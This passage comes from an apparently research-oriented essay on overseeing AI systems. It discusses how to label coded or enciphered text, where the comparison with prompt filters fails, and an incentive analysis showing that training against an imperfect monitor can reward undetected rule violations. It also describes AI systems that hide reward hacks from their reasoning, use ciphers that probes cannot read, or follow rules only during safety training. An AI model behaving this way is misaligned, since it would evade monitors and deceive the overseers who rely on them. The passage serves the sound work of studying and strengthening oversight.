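He et al. labelled their prompts before enciphering them, so the labels also applied to the enciphered versions. This works for any disguise that researchers apply themselves, provided the model recovers the original meaning. Hu et al. planted the traits they later looked for, so they also knew the correct answer in advance. Neither approach provides labels for a code or an effect that nobody designed. Hu et al. acknowledge that they studied only datasets built to have such effects.

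SALVE's 18 successes in 20 runs with planted examples also give an imprecise estimate of its true success rate. If the runs had been independent, that rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The runs covered only four datasets, so the real uncertainty is greater.

Another option is to label a text by what the system does after receiving it. *InGuard* did this and found that many prompts describing something forbidden led to safe pictures. Google also used outcomes to count reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention, because it needed evidence from outside the reasoning. Outcomes are the right thing to measure, and they're easy to measure for pictures, which are finished in seconds and which a person can check at a glance. But the harm from an instruction to an AI agent may appear only after days of work or in rare circumstances, and an overseer can't let a dangerous action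 go ahead just to get a label.

An overseer could also ask a model to translate or judge the text. The labels would then be only as accurate as that model's reading, and the overseer still couldn't read the text to check them. When HaloGuard's checking model rejected accurate Amharic translations, a manual review caught the error. People couldn't do the same review for a code that only models can read.

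Combining the methods could partly solve this. An overseer could hide planted examples among the unknown texts and count how many of the planted ones a model labels correctly, then check its labels on the unknown texts by running a sample of them in a safe test environment. The planted examples would need to include harmless ones in the same code, or the test would repeat the flaw in the 2025 cipher study. Even then, the result would only estimate the model's accuracy on codes that resemble the planted ones.

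### Where the comparison with filters breaks down

A prompt filter screens what a user sends to an image generator. The user may try to get around the filter, but the generator doesn't, and the filter's mistakes don't change how the generator works. An overseer judges the system itself, and developers often train the system on those judgments, so the overseer's mistakes can shape the system.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentives this creates. Baum considers a system that earns a reward for completing a task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor detects that it has broken a safety rule. If q is the chance of detection, breaking the rule pays when:

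reward with violation − q × penalty > reward without violation

Suppose the system earns 10 points if it breaks the rule and 6 if it doesn't, and loses 20 if a violation is detected. With a 30% chance of detection, a violation earns 10 − 6 = 4 points on average, so training favours following the rule. If the system's behaviour changes so that the monitor detects only 10% of violations, a violation earns 8 points on average and training favours breaking the rule. More training can therefore make the system less safe. Baum also argues that a system that can tell safety training from ordinary tasks could learn to follow the rules only during safety training.

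This is a theoretical argument about what training can favour, with no estimate of how often that happens. A developer can also keep q high with a better monitor, although Baum thinks relying on this would lead to a contest that people must not lose even once against a sufficiently dangerous system. Google's accidental penalty is a real example of a similar effect, in which training reduced mentions of a violation more than the violation itself.

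A developer overseeing a more capable system has some advantages over the operator of a filter, who knows little about the user and has only the prompt to go on. The developer can choose the system's training data, run the same test thousands of times and inspect the activations. It can also use a monitor's findings to investigate a problem without turning them into a reward, which removes the direct pressure on the system to satisfy the monitor.

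When He and colleagues taught the model a cipher, the training didn't reward it for changing the activations that the probes read, which limits how far the results apply. They note that they haven't tested their probe against anyone adapting to it. If a developer used a probe's score as part of a system's reward, the probe's earlier AUROC would no longer reliably indicate its performance. The developer would have to measure the AUROC again on the newly trained system, using labels that don't come from the probe.
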